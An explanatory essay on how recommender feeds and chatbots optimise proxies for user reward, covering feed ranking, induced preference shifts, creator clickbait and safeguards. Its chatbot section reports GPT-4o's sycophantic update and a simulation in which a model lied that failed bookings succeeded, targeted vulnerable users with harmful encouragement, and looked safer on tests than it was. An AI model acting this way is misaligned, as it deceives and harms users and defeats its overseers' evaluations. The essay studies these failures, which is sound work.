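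The claim about engagement is plausible, though 50% is high compared with the earlier tests that El Malki and colleagues cite. In 2021, Twitter users who had kept a chronological feed for a long time saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others. In 2020, Meta tried partly chronological feeds, and time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. "Engagement" may also include likes and comments, which could fall further than time spent. But none of this shows that users were worse off. Constantin points out that the bill's supporters regard heavy engagement as the problem, so they want the drop that Mosseri warns about.

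That reply doesn't address the claim about satisfaction. If people told Instagram that they liked the chronological feed much less, the ranking was probably giving them something they valued. But Constantin gives no figure for the drop, and its meaning depends on the survey question and on who received the feed. If Instagram imposed the feed on a random group, the result would be weak evidence about Australians who chose it themselves. When Milli and colleagues asked people on Twitter to judge posts without telling them which ranking had picked each one, the engagement ranking had only a tiny advantage.

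### Whoever posts most

Mosseri's explanation for the drop is more convincing than his numbers. He says that a chronological feed fills up with posts from companies, brands and publishers. Suppose Mara follows 50 friends who each post once a week and five brands that each post four times a day. Her friends produce about seven posts a day and the brands produce twenty, so the brands make up 9% of the accounts she follows but 74% of her feed.

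Constantin replies that Instagram helped to create this problem by rewarding professional accounts for posting so often. That may be true, but it wouldn't make Mara's feed any better on the day she switched. The ranked feed doesn't protect her friends' posts very well either. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), a British think tank's analysis of five platforms including Instagram and TikTok, found that only 18% of the first four posts in users' feeds came from people the users knew.

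Limiting the number of posts from each account is another alternative to engagement ranking, besides a chronological feed. If Mara's feed showed at most one post a day from each account, the brands would supply five posts and her friends would still supply seven, or 58% of the total. This rule needs no information about her behaviour, and she could easily understand it.

It would still depend on whom she follows, which is an imperfect record of what she wants to see. Participants in the Bonsai study said they follow some colleagues because not doing so would seem rude. On TikTok, where people mostly watch strangers, many users may follow too few accounts to provide an evening's viewing.

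### Who says they want a chronological feed

Americans as a whole don't seem to share Mosseri's view. In a 2026 YouGov poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

The poll and Mosseri's satisfaction scores could both be right. A poll counts people, while a survey that picks viewing sessions at random, as Facebook's does, reaches heavy users more often. Suppose that a fifth of the people in the poll are heavy users and open their apps ten times as often as everyone else. They would account for 71% of sessions. If each session counted as one vote, the chronological feed's lead would shrink from 20 points to about 3. Respondents may also have been comparing ideas instead of feeds, and someone who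 likes the idea of seeing friends' posts in order may be disappointed by what those friends post.

The reason heavy users favour the algorithm is less clear. They may use social media a lot because the ranking suits them, but Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. It also reports that the preference for chronological order is strongly tied to age, so age could explain part of the difference if younger people use social media more.

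YouGov's *Most Britons have a negative view of social media companies* reports that 38% of people aged 18 to 24 in Britain spend at least three hours a day on social media, compared with 16% of those over 65. Among people who spend three hours or more a day, 67% want to cut down, compared with 46% of all users. The two polls covered different countries, but their results are compatible, because a person can prefer the algorithm's choice of clips and still want to watch fewer of them.

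A better test would give people each kind of feed for a month, in random order, and then let them choose which to keep. They would be choosing from experience, and the researchers could ask separately how long they wanted to spend on the feed.

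## What happens when a platform optimises its estimate of reward

Suppose a platform has combined surveys, return visits and written instructions into a good estimate of what Mara values. The estimate reflects her tastes, the clips on offer and the meaning of her signals when the platform collected its data. Once the platform ranks clips by this estimate, all three can change, often in ways that raise the estimated value without benefiting Mara.

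### Changing the user to suit the feed

A recommender can raise its score by finding clips that suit Mara's tastes, or by giving her tastes that are easier to suit. A short-sighted system chooses each clip only for her reaction to that clip, so the clip's effect on her future tastes doesn't influence the choice. A system that plans ahead can choose a clip that gets a weaker reaction now if it leads to stronger ones later. Kuaishou's RLUR, for example, accounts for how today's clips affect later visits.

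Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied this incentive in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Their simulated users drifted towards tastes that they expected the feed to serve well. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so a feed could get more engagement from them. A recommender that planned ahead moved users away from their original tastes and gathered them around one that was easy to serve. Its average engagement was 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted recommender. When the researchers judged the same choices by the users' original tastes, the recommender that planned ahead did worse, scoring −0.08 compared with 1.99 for the short-sighted one.

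A company would see only the first pair of numbers and would probably conclude that its recommendations had improved, as MTRec's developers did when viewing time rose.

The researchers designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would increase the recommender's reward, and they noted that nobody had yet measured how much real recommenders change tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less far, so short-sightedness protected them only partly.

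### Which Mara should count?

If a feed changes what Mara likes, she may be truly satisfied with it afterwards. Suppose it can show her mainly science or mainly angry political clips in each of two months. At first, a month of science is worth 5 to her and a month of politics is worth 2. But a first month of politics would change her tastes, making a second month of politics worth 9 and a month of science worth 1.

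| Whose judgement counts | Science in both months | Politics in both months |
|---|---|---|
| Mara as she is at the start | 10 | 4 |
| Mara as she is in each month | 10 | 11 |
| Mara as she is at the end | 10 | 18 |

A platform that looks one month ahead shows science, because 5 is more than 2. If it looks two months ahead and adds up her satisfaction as it occurs, it shows politics. It would favour politics by much more if it asked her at the end to judge both months.

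*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that recommenders trained to plan ahead implicitly use the month-by-month standard, because they add up users' reactions as they come in. Relying on the final judgement leaves even more room for influence, because it ignores any earlier objections.

Whether relying on the starting judgement is safer depends on when the platform starts. If it first measures Mara's tastes after her month of politics, it will steer her back to politics whenever her interest fades. People's original wishes can also lead them into a life they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and keep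 him at it.

If the political clips were classical music, the table would be the same, but many people would welcome the change in Mara. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example and conclude that the mathematics of the problem may not be enough to identify the right standard. More data would not help, because the example already specifies exactly what Mara wants before and after the change.

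Making the platform look less far ahead can prevent some kinds of influence. If politics were worth 7 to the changed Mara instead of 9, it would yield less than science over two months (9 versus 10) but more over three (16 versus 15). Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that when the change is permanent and the changed user yields a higher average reward, a platform that looks far enough ahead will always do best by changing her. But a platform that considers only today's click has no reason to avoid clickbait, which gets a click today and reduces trust later.

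### A bedtime campaign that retrained the feed

In June 2026, Luo and colleagues reported that celebrity videos meant to encourage people to go to bed raised late-night use by 14.75%. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The researchers compared 100,000 users whose feeds could receive the campaign's boost with 100,000 whose feeds could not.

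The intervention was very small. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded reminders, and the platform stopped boosting these for a user once one had appeared in that user's feed. The boost added at most one clip per user, on a platform that serves the average user about 400 a day. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

The effects outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Over those eight weeks, the share of recommendations was 3.9% larger for games and 2.5% larger for anime than in the control group, while the share for videos about books fell by 2.4%. The largest gains were generally in subjects that fans of celebrity videos already tended to watch. This pattern is the main evidence that the recommender had learned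 from responses to the reminders. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change.

Luo and colleagues believe that the responses revealed tastes people already had. People became more likely to watch what the feed recommended in nearly every category. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been especially large for videos on related subjects. The broad increase is good evidence against an advertising effect, but the viewing data can't rule out that weeks of altered recommendations changed people's tastes.

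Two of the paper's other results are weaker. The researchers expected the recommender to learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates fit that expectation, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The paper also reports that late-night use rose 93% among people whom the boost caused to see a reminder. The baseline for that percentage is average late-night use across a much wider group, and about a third of the users studied never opened the app during those hours. People who scroll at 3 a.m. start from a higher level, so their proportional increase was probably smaller.

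The study did not measure sleep or wellbeing, so it shows that the campaign failed to reduce use but not whether the users were worse off.

### Behaviour as a message to the feed

People who know that a feed learns from them can also act to teach it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do, using a music player built for the study. The analysis covers 657 people who each had two five-minute listening sessions. The player picked songs at random throughout, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers told them.

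Half the participants were told that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. Compared with the others, they liked or disliked 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more within five seconds, and listened to each song for less time on average. The shorter listening times came from people who had more reason to care about what the player learned, though a platform would normally read them as a lack of interest.

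Before the second session, the researchers also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group rated 11.7 songs on average and the second rated 6.4. A wish to please the researchers may explain part of this difference but not all of it, because people told about listening time rated 3.0 fewer songs than people told nothing, even though their instructions did not mention ratings. There was only weak evidence that they also listened longer to favourites and cut other songs short.

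In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they behaved this way on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked because they didn't want too much of it. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. Shirali's model requires users to plan ahead like this. The experiment suggests that many can, at least for ten minutes with a music player, but they may do it less when watching a video feed late at night.

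If Mara swipes away gossip she would have enjoyed, she is acting on a wish that doesn't show in her usual viewing. But the platform can't tell whether she swiped for that reason or out of boredom, and the meaning of the swipe depends on how she thinks the feed works.

When a company explains its ranking, users' beliefs about how their actions affect it can change. A user who learns that X weights copied links far more heavily than likes might start copying links to posts on which she would previously have clicked "like". The platform would then have more copied links in its data, but each would be weaker evidence of how much she valued the post.

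### What creators make in response

Creators also adapt to the ranking, and their choices affect what everyone can watch. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for recommendations. They can invest in quality, which users like, or in tricks such as sensational language, which users dislike. Both increase engagement, but tricks are cheaper. In one version of the model:

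engagement = quality + tricks

user's utility = baseline + quality − tricks/t

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks. She rejects any item with negative utility, so a platform that ranks by engagement recommends the most engaging item she will accept.

Suppose the baseline and t are both 1. An item with one unit of tricks and no quality gives the user a utility of zero, the lowest she will accept. To add another half-unit of tricks, the creator must add half a unit of quality to keep her. Creators therefore invest in quality only to make up for their tricks, and the items that get the most engagement can be high in both while still giving her zero utility. If the platform chose at random among acceptable items, creators would gain nothing by adding tricks or quality, and every item would have a utility of 1, so in this example engagement ranking is worse for the user than random recommendation.

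Making tricks harder to use can even lower the average quality of what people consume, because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to offset them. The model also applies to watch time, if quality is what Kleinberg and colleagues call span and the trick is what they call moreishness. Their guarantee that engagement is a safe guide requires a catalogue with little moreish content. If ranking by watch time rewards creators for making content more moreish, a catalogue that meets this condition may stop meeting it.

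Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and tricks in data from Milli and colleagues' Twitter study, which included answers from 1,730 people. They measured a post's tricks by its author's anger and its quality by its number of likes. The two were weakly correlated, at 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. But likes are a doubtful measure of quality. If anger itself attracts likes, the same correlation would appear even if angry authors put no extra effort into their posts.

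In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) similarly argues that people who post learn "what travels" from ranking, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. He contrasts an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, which changed people's feeds without measurably changing several political attitudes, with a later one on X that found some shifts in opinion. Neither result rules out an effect on the supply of information, because when researchers change the feeds of scattered individuals, those individuals and the comparison group still see posts by people who have learned from the same ranking.

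Switching to a chronological feed would not fully protect Mara from this either, because the accounts she follows may still write for the ranked feed. In the Twitter data, the link between anger and likes for political tweets was no weaker in chronological feeds (0.14) than in engagement-ranked ones (0.09).

### Chatbots trained on approval

A platform that distrusts watch time might use explicit approval instead, such as a thumbs-up. OpenAI used this signal when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release.

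According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). It called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations.

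Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' approval.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already produced more extreme behaviour in simulation. They started with a version of Llama 3 that its developer had trained to be safe. They repeatedly collected its conversations with simulated users, then trained it to give more of the responses the users approved of and fewer of those they disliked.

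In one setting, simulated users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and some approved of responses that encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users approved, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

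An average score would hardly reveal this pattern. If harmful encouragement raised approval among the vulnerable 2% from 40% to 90%, the company would see a small improvement of one percentage point in overall approval. A personalised feed could harm a small group in the same way.

Language models played the users in these experiments. The researchers acknowledge that most real people would not give such ratings, but their result requires only that some do. They also found harmful behaviour in a second family of models, including one more than three times the size of the first.

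### Safeguards

The most direct way to keep a recommender from changing users' tastes is to penalise it for doing so. Carroll and colleagues tried this in their 2022 simulation by also scoring each choice by the user's original tastes and by the tastes she would have developed with a random feed. Engagement for the recommender that planned ahead fell from 7.49 to 5.28, while its score by original tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21. The penalty also worked when the system had to learn from past behaviour how tastes change. But the researchers assumed they knew roughly how tastes lead to choices, which a real platform would have to work out. A strong penalty could also stop a feed from introducing Mara to classical music.

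In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose allowing only policies that every possible version of the user would consider at least as good as leaving her alone. If science is the default in the two-month example, the original Mara objects to even one month of politics, so the platform can do nothing. The researchers compared eight standards in all and found that each either encourages undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be of much use.

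For chatbots, Williams and colleagues tested two common safeguards. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. But it improved scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking experiment the chatbot stopped lying about whether the booking had succeeded and began talking users out of making it, which is harder to detect.

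OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' doubts block a launch even when metrics are good. The second promise addresses the 2025 failure most directly, since testers had noticed something wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that people later regret, but it could also reward a chatbot for changing people so that they don't regret it. Neither of the company's posts reports whether the changes worked.

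Immorlica and colleagues show that ranking by quality would remove creators' incentive to use tricks, but a platform often can't observe quality. If it ranked by survey answers instead, creators would compete for good survey answers. They also suggest that publishing the ranking formula might raise average quality by making tricks easier and forcing creators to compensate with better content. Users would not necessarily benefit, because the extra quality would only offset the extra tricks.

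Luo and colleagues recommend judging interventions over longer periods and by their effects on the whole system. Their own study followed users for eight weeks after the campaign, long enough to see the effect on total use fade and the effect on late-night use persist. A platform could also keep responses to a bedtime campaign out of its training data. To test this, it could exclude the responses of a random half of the users who receive the reminders, from both their profiles and the shared model. If late-night use then rose only in the other half, the platform would know that the recommender's learning from those responses caused the rise, and that excluding them prevents it.
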